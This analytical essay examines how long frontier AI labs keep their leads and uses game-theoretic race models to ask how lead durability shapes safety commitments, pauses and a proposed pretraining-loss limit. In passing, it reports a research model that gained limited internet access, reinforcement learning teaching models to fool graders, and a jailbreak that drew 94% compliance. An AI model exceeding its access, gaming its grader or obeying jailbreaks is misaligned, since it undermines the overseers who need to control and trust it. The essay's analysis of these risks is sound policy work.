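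Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026 but didn't release to the public, looked like a bigger break from the trend. On the company's internal version of the index, it was 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. It scored 165 on Epoch AI's separate cybersecurity index, three points more than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released 16 days later. By October, GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had both reached 171, according to Mantell and Stewart. The best open-weight model, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, was still five points below Mythos Preview after six months. Some of these scores are based on only a few tests.

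Claude Fable 5.2 took its five-point lead, equal to about four months of progress, on 9 November 2026. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have had the model well under way when Fable 5.2 appeared. The public lead lasted about a week, but we can infer little from that about how far apart the two companies were in their research.

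Whether there is a tie also depends on the test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable, when Epoch AI graded models by hand on tasks from its own work. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) put Astra first on their benchmark of 206 professional tasks but found it weak at software engineering.

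### How far behind the followers are

Most estimates put open-weight and Chinese models three to seven months behind the frontier. Epoch AI and its researchers produced all the figures below except the UK AI Security Institute's, which Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Followers and measure | Period | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
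| Open-weight models, general index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, general index | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| Chinese models, general index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Open-weight models, cybersecurity (UK AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Open-weight models, furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | 7 months |
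| Open-weight models, cybersecurity index | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The rows overlap because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The four-month figure counts an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed one is significantly better, while the six-month figure counts it as level only if it has the higher score. The average gap in early 2026 was 8 points, or about seven months at 14 points a year, so the stricter six-month figure is probably the better guide.

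Nearly all these numbers measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from the time lead, which depends on how fast the follower improves from now on. A follower 8 points behind needs seven months to reach the frontier's current level if it gains 14 points a year, but almost ten months if it gains 10.

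Lags also grow and shrink as leaders release new models and others catch up. On a composite of four tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model Llama 2 scored 40, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76. Open models didn't close that gap until July 2024. But by December, seven months after GPT-4o came out, DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched it, scoring 94.1 to GPT-4o's 95.5. Measuring a lag just before the leader's next release can make a follower look closer than it usually is.

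It is hard to tell from these figures whether the lag is growing, because the change from three months to four is small and the later cybersecurity estimates measure something else. Zhipu AI's chief executive, Tang Jie, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Epoch AI thinks it is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of chip supply and export controls.

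### Turnover, entry and unreleased models

This record is good evidence that none of the three leading companies can easily keep a lead over the other two. Even a company that seems to have fallen behind can recover quickly. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 157 in early September 2026, and its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in mid-October, three points below the top score. Part of that nine-point rise is because Flash is a smaller model than Argon.

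Many companies outside the leading group have reached levels the leaders had already passed, and a few have come close to the frontier. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, Meta's Muse Spark was less than 3 points below the record when it came out in April. But no company from outside the group had taken first place on the index by November, and every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from an American developer. Past turnover is therefore much stronger evidence that the leaders will keep swapping places than that newcomers will displace them.

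Release schedules complicate even the first prediction. Suppose company A is always two months ahead of company B in its internal work. Each releases its best model every four months, and B releases three months after A. B's new model is then one month more advanced than A's latest release, so B has the best public model for one month in every four despite always being behind internally. Korinek and Vipra note that OpenAI repeatedly released updates shortly after losing first place, which suggests that it had improvements ready.

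Outsiders may be unable to test the strongest models. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* explains that nobody could independently evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic hadn't released it publicly. Even with the public version, Fable 5, safeguards sent about 8% of the tasks in one popular index to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Epoch AI warns that unreleased models may make the true gap between open and closed models larger than its estimate. Among the leading developers, the gap between unreleased models could be larger or smaller than the gap between public ones.

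### When AI does most of the research

For most of this period, people did nearly all the research. Many of the ways rivals caught up depended on those people talking to one another, publishing papers and changing jobs. If AI systems inside one company do most of the work, rivals may have fewer people to hire and fewer papers to read. If the company also keeps those systems off the market, rivals can't distil them.

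Faster progress would also make the remaining delays matter more, because a copier would fall further behind during each training run. INET lists the use of advanced AI to build its successor among the forces that could let a leading lab pull far ahead. Epoch AI expects a similar effect because developers with more compute can run more AI researchers, so the capability gap could widen even if the compute gap stays the same.

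On the other hand, access to a leader's model becomes more valuable to rivals once that model can do research. A stolen or rented copy of a capable AI researcher might contribute a great deal to a rival's next model, whereas GPT-4 couldn't have designed GPT-5. Whitfill's argument would then be strongest, provided that leaders still need to sell their best models to pay for chips.

The delay between a company first using a model internally and selling it may therefore become a better predictor of how long leads will last than the order of models on a public index. If that delay grows from weeks to many months while AI takes over more of the research, the short leads of 2024 to 2026 will be a poor guide to later ones.

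## How the durability of a lead changes the incentive to race

### What being first is worth

A developer that is tempted to cut safety work to get ahead has to guess how long it would stay ahead. Suppose first place brings an extra profit of p a year, the developer discounts future profit at a rate r, and rivals overtake leaders at a rate of h a year. The chance of still leading after t years is e^(−ht), and profit earned then is worth e^(−rt) of its face value today. Adding up all future profit gives

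value of being first = ∫ p e^(−(r + h)t) dt = p / (r + h)

With a profit of 10 a year and a discount rate of 10%, a permanent lead is worth 100. If leads last six months on average, h (the yearly rate at which leads end) is 2, and being first is worth only about 4.8. A lower discount rate adds little to the value of a short lead. Halving it to 5% doubles the value of a permanent lead to 200 but raises the value of the six-month lead to about 4.9.

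The formula stops counting once a rival takes over, but a former leader can come back. Suppose two developers keep overtaking each other at the same rate h. Let L be the value of being in front and F the value of being behind. Then

rL = p − h(L − F) and rF = h(L − F)

which gives L − F = p / (r + 2h) and L + F = p / r. With six-month leads, L is 51.2 and F is 48.8. Overtaking the leader today gains the follower only 2.4, while dropping out would cost it 48.8. Leapfrogging therefore gives developers little reason to hurry for any one lead and a strong reason to stay in the race.

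We can use the same numbers to calculate how much danger a follower would accept. If it could take the lead at once by running a risk q of a disaster that wipes out all its future profit, it would gain when (1 − q)L > F, which means q < r / (r + h).

| Average length of a lead | Value of one spell in front | Gain from overtaking now | Largest risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent | 100 | 100 | 100% |
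| 10 years | 50 | 33 | 50% |
| 2 years | 17 | 9.1 | 17% |
| 6 months | 4.8 | 2.4 | 4.8% |

A race with short leads can still be dangerous because developers must decide so often whether to gamble. If every change of leader carried a 4% chance of disaster and there were two changes a year, the chance of a disaster within ten years would be 56%. The table also assumes that a patient follower can take the lead safely later. If the next change of leader will be just as risky, waiting doesn't avoid the risk, and the follower does better to gamble now.

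### The race before a lock-in

Developers may expect leads to be short for now but permanent later, for example once AI does most AI research. Suppose that whichever of two developers is ahead T years from now stays ahead for good, and that this permanent lead is worth 100. Until then they overtake each other every six months on average (h = 2 per year), so today's leader will be ahead at that date with probability ½(1 + e^(−2hT)).

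| Time until the lock-in | Chance that today's leader is in front at the lock-in | What leading today adds to the expected prize |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 51% | 2 |
| 6 months | 57% | 13 |
| 3 months | 68% | 36 |
| 1 month | 86% | 71 |

A lead hardly matters a year before the lock-in, but a month before, it is worth most of the prize, and the temptation to skip a month of testing is very strong. After the lock-in, the leader can slow down without losing its position, much as both firms reduce their effort in Vickers's tug-of-war model once the gap is wide.

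Some people do expect the leader to stay ahead for good. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that being months behind could mean being behind permanently (quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, which disputes the usual framing of the race). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such fears could lead otherwise responsible people to cut corners, and officials to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI.

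*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) calculates how much harder labs race when a head start counts for more. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their compute to put into capability research during a "takeoff", which begins when AI automates machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Finishing earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but it also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three, because safety knowledge has had less time to build up.

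| Effect of a one-year head start on a lab's odds against a rival | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 1.6 times | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 2.5 times (baseline) | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 6 times | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The baseline row is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, assumed the 50% research share, and then calculated how decisive a head start must be for labs to choose that share. The other rows show how labs would respond if a head start were more or less decisive, but they are based on the same pessimistic scenario.

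In the same model, instant diffusion almost stops the race. If every lab published its findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research because that research would advance everyone. The labs would then slow to the pace that is best for them jointly, taking 69 months and running a 6% risk. This is a limiting case, because real publication comes with delays, labs keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

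### When a team can trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this trade-off. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely. Here e is the enmity between teams, so at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

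Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and the best is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can expect s(1 − e) from letting it win. To win itself, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − Δ, which is then also roughly its expected payoff. It will do so if s − Δ is greater than s(1 − e), or in other words if s is greater than Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses

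s = Δ/e

or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.2 allows the leader a safety level of 20%, and a lead of 0.5 allows 50%. Halving the enmity doubles both figures. A bigger lead makes the race safer here because the leader can afford more precautions before the runner-up is tempted to undercut it.

Armstrong and colleagues give formulas for the overall risk of disaster under different assumptions about what the teams know. With m = 4, so that capability matters a good deal more than corner-cutting, the results are:

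| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 8% | 33% | 5% | 4% |
| Everybody's | 23% | 45% | 12% | 27% |

When capabilities are public, extra teams raise the risk by narrowing the lead. With n teams, the average gap between the top two is m/(n + 1), so for m = 4 it falls from 1.33 with two teams to 0.67 with five. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. A weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which becomes less likely as teams are added, so extra teams can slightly reduce the danger when enmity is low.

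Information does harm in this table because the leader learns how close its rival is. But the leader can also learn that its rival is far behind. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that public information is usually less risky than private information when both effects are included. It also finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small advantage in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. Armstrong and colleagues assume the extreme case, in which the highest score always wins.

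The model has a single finish and a single disaster, so the winner's lead is permanent by assumption. We can treat a shorter-lived lead as lower enmity (e), since losing is less painful for a team that can win next time. With Δ at 0.2, cutting e from 1 to 0.25 raises the leader's safety from 20% to 80%.

### More competitors, and races nobody should want to win

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. In the model, when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they put more of it into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

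Suppose a firm's chance of winning is proportional to its speed, and it moves 10% faster than its otherwise equal rivals. With one rival, its chance rises from 50% to 52.4%, a relative gain of about 5%. With four rivals, it rises from 20% to 21.6%, a relative gain of about 8%. The safety the firm gives up lowers the value of winning by the same proportion in both cases, so the firm has a stronger incentive to trade safety for speed when it has more rivals.

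Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so it may as well try to win.

Suppose safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to anyone else, every firm loses 150 in a catastrophe, and AGI leads to catastrophe half the time. Winning is then worth −25 on average (50 − 75). A firm that drops out while its only rival continues expects −75, while one that stays in with an even chance of winning expects −50. Both firms therefore race, although both would prefer that neither did. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result with a model in which rivals choose when to deploy.

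A shorter lead also weakens the incentive to race. If winning is worth only 5 because the lead will be short, the firm gains just 1.25 by staying in the race and would drop out if racing cost more than that.

Extra resources always speed up AGI, but their effect on safety depends on the critical size. In a market below that size, where firms have something to gain from reaching AGI, more resources per firm can make AGI safer. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few developers.

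Models disagree on whether more competitors mean more danger. Polborn (2025) found that the danger comes from having at least two competitors and that each additional one makes the players less reckless. In Gan's model, going from two labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, and a fourth raises it to 81%. But that calculation assumes that the industry's total hazard for a given research share doesn't change with the number of labs. If each new lab adds its own hazard, labs may respond by doing less research, although Gan finds that total risk still rises in the cases he calculates.

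Competition can also make firms wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, but that they may delay to learn from a rival's experiments instead of running their own. Waiting is more attractive if a late entrant can still overtake the first mover.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a number, W. A country gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − W for losing safely, and racing lowers the chance of a safe outcome to 85%. If W is below 0.15 and the rival pauses, the country does better by pausing too, because even certain victory in a race would be worth only 0.85 on average, less than losing safely. With a larger W, the decision depends on how much racing improves the country's odds of winning.

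### When catching up makes a race safer

In Armstrong's model with public information, a bigger gap never makes the race less safe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a bigger gap's effect on safety depends on whether the country behind could realistically win by cutting corners.

In one model, two states learn more about a military technology over time. Each can deploy the technology early or wait until it understands it better. In one example, deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries an 11% risk of disaster, while deploying a version one step below its limit carries a 1% risk. A state that is behind has only the dangerous option. If it catches up, it can get the same performance from a version it understands.

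A state far behind has little to gain from deploying a weak technology, so it waits. If it gets closer, its technology becomes good enough to be worth a gamble, provided that losing would be bad enough. If it then draws level, it may become careful again. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a race in which runners who are neck and neck may not risk cheating, those far behind give up, and those in between can win only by cheating. When the follower gambles, the leader may take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster.

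Closing the gap lowers the danger when enmity is high and the follower is already fairly capable, but raises it when enmity is moderate or the follower is weak. Chip controls that hold China back without taking it out of contention could leave the country in the most dangerous position, particularly if its leaders think the winner's lead will be permanent.

Small safety improvements can also increase the total risk of disaster by making deployment worthwhile. In an example with fairly low enmity, the follower doesn't use the technology if full deployment carries an 18% risk of disaster, but does if the risk is 16%. Large enough improvements reduce the total risk.

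### An experiment with people

All these models assume that players calculate their choices. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave by pairing online participants as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned them more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, but the winner could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the winner's share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum set at 10%, 60% or 90%.

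The incentive to play unsafe depends heavily on the maximum risk. Against a rival that always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe earns 59 on average. A player who always plays unsafe earns 109 if the maximum risk is 10%, 49 if it is 60%, and 12 if it is 90%.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, and the data supported neither. People played unsafe about as often at 60% as at 90%, and their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task, didn't predict their choices. The researchers then looked for what did predict them in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants.

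The clearest pattern was imitation. Among players who were level and had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just played unsafe. The evidence on position is weaker. After both had played safe, each further step behind was associated with 27% or 34% higher odds of playing unsafe, depending on whether the analysis accounted for the player's first move. Only the 34% estimate was statistically significant, and only just (p = 0.048). If the player had just played unsafe and the rival safe, being further ahead was instead associated with slightly more unsafe play.

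The title therefore puts the weaker finding first. Neither finding establishes a cause, because players' positions and their rivals' moves both depended on what had happened earlier in the game. The prize was also the same for everyone, so the experiment doesn't test whether people race harder for a lead that will last longer. In a follow-up with frontier language models, *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the models followed more extreme strategies than people did.

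### Spending a lead on safety

A developer that is a year ahead can in principle stop for several months, test its models, and resume while still in front. Armstrong's formula supports this, since the leader's safety rises with its lead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds a similar pattern in a model where two firms can change speed at any time and the danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of safety research. In its "pacing" strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader advances a chosen distance beyond what safety research can handle, then pauses until either safety research or its rival catches up.

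The leader pauses only if the danger to its own profits is large enough. Suppose both firms' profits grow by 4% a year if they race and by 2% if they advance in step with safety research. Two evenly matched firms are then better off staying in step with safety research if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 2% a year. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) applies the idea of a protective lead to countries. The company argues that tighter chip controls and action against distillation could lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which would give democracies time to set rules. It says that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing, and governments would hesitate to regulate. It also thinks safety talks with China would go best from a position of strength.

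Anthropic supports this with evidence that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In a US government test using a common jailbreak, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. This is a reason to worry about China leading, but it doesn't show that American developers would use the extra time from a lead for safety. The paper makes three recommendations, which are to tighten chip controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad, and none of them commits anyone to slow down. Anthropic would benefit commercially from all three, although its chief executive called in September 2026 for slowing frontier development.

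It is also hard for one company to use its country's lead to make time for safety work. If American developers are a year ahead of China but within two weeks of one another, the first to pause for three months loses its place to another American company. Anthropic's public lead in November 2026 lasted about a week. A national lead provides time for safety work only if the American companies slow down together or the government makes them.

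When a developer should use its lead to pause for safety depends on whether the lead is growing. A pause sets the developer back, and that setback grows over time if leads reinforce themselves but shrinks if they tend to fade. A developer with a self-reinforcing lead has the most room for caution in the long run, but it also has the strongest reason to delay, and that reason will still apply next year. Delaying may sometimes be right, because later models are more dangerous to leave untested.

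Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, criticizes a policy in which governments drop safety rules to gain speed and plan to impose them once they are securely ahead. This makes sense only if a temporary burst of speed produces a lasting lead. Abiri argues that it doesn't, because efficiency gains, open models and employees changing jobs spread capabilities within months. On a popular ranking based on users' votes, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On the knowledge test MMLU, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024.

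The MMLU figure exaggerates the convergence because the test has a maximum score. Chinese models were still months behind, so Abiri is right that leads have been short, but the gap hasn't vanished. Abiri and Anthropic also disagree about chip controls. He cites a study of 30 semiconductor companies that found no sign that the controls had slowed innovation. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

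Abiri concedes that giving up regulation might be rational if a year's superiority brought decisive benefits, such as securing critical infrastructure or a breakthrough in defence. Even a short lead may bring such benefits if it comes at the right moment, as in the lock-in example. Otherwise, short leads weaken the case for dropping safety rules, because a country that falls a few months behind can recover. A short lead also gives the leader only a few months to spend on safety.

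## What makes safety commitments hold or fail

A promise to slow down lasts only while each developer expects to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Economists study such promises with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice repeatedly and can react to each other's earlier choices.

Suppose two developers choose in every round whether to hold back or race. If both hold back, each gets 3, and if both race, each gets 1. A developer that races while its rival holds back gets 5, but the rival then notices, and both race from the next round on. A payoff loses 10% of its value for every round the developers have to wait for it. The two options are then worth

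restraint: 3 / (1 − 0.9) = 30

cheating: 5 + 0.9 × 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 14

Restraint holds because the cheater gains 2 once and loses 2 in every later round.

This depends on the threat of retaliation, which a permanent lead would remove. Suppose that a round of cheating brings, with probability q, a permanent lead worth 100 from the next round on. Cheating is then worth

5 + 0.9 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 14 + 81q

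and restraint fails once q passes 16/81, or about 0.20. If leads are less durable and being ahead is worth only 50, restraint survives until q reaches about 0.44. If being ahead is worth less than about 28, even a certain lead wouldn't justify cheating.

Mutual racing is also stable. A developer that expects its rival to race does best by racing, so both can end up with a payoff of 1 per round even though both would prefer 3. A promise can therefore fail just because the developers doubt each other.

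### Slow detection and false alarms

If the rival takes several rounds to find out, the cheater collects 5 in each of those rounds, along with a new chance q of a permanent lead.

| Rounds before the rival responds | Value of cheating if no permanent lead is possible | Chance per round of a permanent lead at which restraint fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 20% |
| 2 | 17.6 | 8.6% |
| 3 | 20.8 | 4.6% |
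| 4 | 23.8 | 2.5% |
| 7 | 30.9 | Fails at any chance |

If each round lasts a month, a developer that can hide its work until a release four months later will cheat if doing so gives it at least a 2.5% chance per month of a permanent lead. If inspectors would catch it within a month, it will cheat only if that chance is at least 20%.

False alarms also weaken restraint. Suppose a faulty measurement has a 5% chance in each round of making an honest developer look like a cheater and setting off the race. Restraint is then worth 23.8 instead of 30, and it fails once q passes 12%. The developers could agree to forgive a first offence, but that would weaken the deterrent against cheating.

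A government can punish a cheater even when the cheater's rivals no longer can. At q = 0.3, cheating is worth 38.3, which is 8.3 more than restraint, so a fine or loss of market access that costs the cheater more than 8.3 would restore restraint.

### What each kind of race requires

If one developer can gain a permanent lead, an agreement has to come before anyone is close to doing so. Suppose each developer gets 30 from restraint. If they race, half the time disaster leaves both with nothing, and otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing. Two evenly matched developers each expect 25 from racing, so both prefer restraint. In the earlier lock-in example, today's leader has a 57% chance of winning with six months to go and a 68% chance with three. With those odds, it expects 28.5 from racing at six months and 34 at three, so it would sign at six months but refuse at three. Verification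 matters most in this kind of race, because a few weeks of undetected cheating could decide the winner.

If a small group pulls ahead of the rest, an agreement needs only a few parties, who can watch one another closely. But outsiders bear much of the risk. Suppose going faster earns three companies a total of 20 but adds a 1% risk of a disaster in which they would lose 300 and everyone else would lose 10,000. The companies' expected loss is only 3, so they agree to go faster, even though everyone else's expected loss is 100. An agreement may therefore permit too much danger even if every party keeps it, which is a reason to give outsiders a say in its terms.

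A developer loses less by pausing if newcomers often overtake the leaders, because a developer that loses its place can hope to regain it. But the agreement has to cover the newcomers. If the leaders paused, an outsider five points behind would catch up in about four months if it kept improving at the frontier's recent pace. A law that applies to any model above a set capability level would cover newcomers without needing their signatures. Convergence creates a similar problem. No developer gains much by cheating, but the number of developers to watch keeps growing.

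Nobody yet knows whether leads in frontier AI will compound, which makes conditional commitments attractive. A developer that makes one promises to restrain itself only while its rivals do the same, so it loses little if they refuse. Early monitoring is also useful because it can show whether leads are starting to compound, and because developers are more likely to admit inspectors while none of them has a decisive advantage to protect.

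### Promises to pause

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a letter calling on all labs to stop their largest training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, writes that the letter drew tens of thousands of signatures but no lab paused, since none could be confident the others would follow. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

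Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development it couldn't make safe, whatever its rivals did, but dropped that promise in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) describes the change as also removing key tripwires for AI that improves itself.

By June Anthropic had moved to a conditional position. Felstead quotes an essay in which the company's research institute expects that Anthropic would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The institute argues that stopping alone would only change who is in front.

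The repeated game supports part of that argument, since a developer that holds back whatever its rival does gives the rival no reason to do the same. But the new position commits Anthropic to very little for now, because no system exists to verify a pause and rivals therefore can't meet the condition. The essay acknowledges that a credible pause needs a trigger, a rule for ending it and someone to adjudicate. The history also shows how easily a company can withdraw a promise it wrote for itself.

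Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI committed to first confirm that the risks have really changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to make sure that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

A clause that lets OpenAI relax its safety rules in response to a careless competitor protects OpenAI from that competitor, but it is a poor deterrent, because a company that neglects safety may not mind OpenAI relaxing its rules. If every developer had such a clause, one careless release could loosen safeguards across the industry. A safer clause would make permission to relax the rules depend on how capable the careless developer's system was and how many other developers were still keeping to the rules.

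In August 2026, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited internet access. At its recent pace, the frontier advances about 0.4 points in eleven days, and in mid-November OpenAI's new model still roughly tied for first place. Such short pauses set a company back very little, even if leads compound slowly. They also protect the company from its own models, so we can infer little from them about whether OpenAI would stop for months for everyone's benefit.

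Anthropic announced two voluntary delays on 30 November. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve the next one.

| Delay | Cost at 14 index points a year, if all progress stopped |
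|---|---|
| 14 days (Anthropic's own wait) | 0.5 points |
| Six weeks (Anthropic's pretraining delay) | 1.6 points |
| 60 to 90 days (proposed law) | 2.3 to 3.5 points |

The real costs are probably smaller, because other work continues in the meantime. Anthropic accepts a much shorter wait when it waits alone than it would if its rivals had to wait too, as we would expect from a company worried about losing its place. Its share price rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors don't seem to have expected much damage.

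### The July statement and the case against Anthropic

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which now has 1,386 signatures. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development, but none of the signatories promised to slow down. The signatories include Amodei, Kaplan, Pachocki and Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist.

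The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the main criticisms: that the companies want rules that suit themselves, that signing is an empty gesture, that the signatories are naive about China, and that the industry could stop this work without Washington. The last criticism is stronger against chief executives, who could at least slow their own companies, than against ordinary researchers, who can't.

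The statement may still help in a smaller way. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because it helps establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In the repeated game, developers can get stuck racing because each doubts that the others would prefer to stop, and a public statement by so many senior staff reduces that doubt. The statement doesn't change the incentive to cheat for a developer that expects to win permanently by doing so. Schulman also wants the labs to start designing mechanisms before the government gets involved.

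In November, public figures including the psychologist Steven Pinker and co-founders of xAI and Hugging Face signed a statement that called for curbs on Anthropic's political influence and accused the company of a reckless bid for technological dominance. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of warning the public about self-improving AI while describing it to investors as a competitive advantage. The institute also points to the company's disclosure that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, and to METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress has nearly doubled.

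Amodei defends Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), arguing that a successful company can start a "race to the top" by showing that safe practices are compatible with commercial success. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of these practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this strategy works best for the leader and that being ahead also speeds up the field.

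His account is plausible for practices that require little sacrifice and attract staff. It is less convincing for a long pause, because a rival that paused could lose its place at the front. The critics are right that a company that cites competition as the reason it must continue has to accept that it adds to that competition. A pause by the leader could change who is in front, but it would also slow followers somewhat if they learn from the leader's releases.

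But stopping alone would be very risky if OpenAI immediately took the lead and kept going. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president, wants Anthropic to stop pursuing self-improving AI immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. The law would keep competitors from pulling ahead, but Anthropic would have no such protection until it passed.

### A limit based on pretraining loss

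Pachocki has made the most concrete proposal for a shared limit. He expects further transformative capabilities when a model's log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. At that level, the model typically gives the correct next word fragment a probability of about 50%. He wants developers to agree in advance how to evaluate such models. Before crossing a limit, developers would have to reach a milestone, such as building a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

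There may be little time to agree. If OpenAI starts from a loss of 0.76 and continues at the recent rate that Cotra and Denain estimate, it will reach that window in five or six months. At its average rate since GPT-4, it would take a year and a half to two years.

A limit on loss covers progress that a limit on compute would miss, because loss falls when a company finds better pretraining algorithms, even if the company uses no more compute. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*) also consider a loss limit harder to manipulate than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is a definite number.

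According to oaoage, Kaplan's first objection to using loss alone as a limit is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 show the same pattern.

Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be riskier. This concern is reasonable, because companies would probably use reinforcement learning more if it were their only way to improve models, and it can teach a model to fool its grader. Larsen and colleagues think further training may already be able to turn today's pretrained models into superhuman AI researchers, which could then build still better systems despite the limit.

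His remaining objection is that developers can move the number by changing the training data or the format of the test. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a company trains a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model gives Z a probability of zero, so its loss is infinite on any text that contains one, and it appears to be far below the capability limit. An auditor would easily spot this trick, but subtler ones might be hard to tell from legitimate choices, such as training a model to predict several fragments at once.

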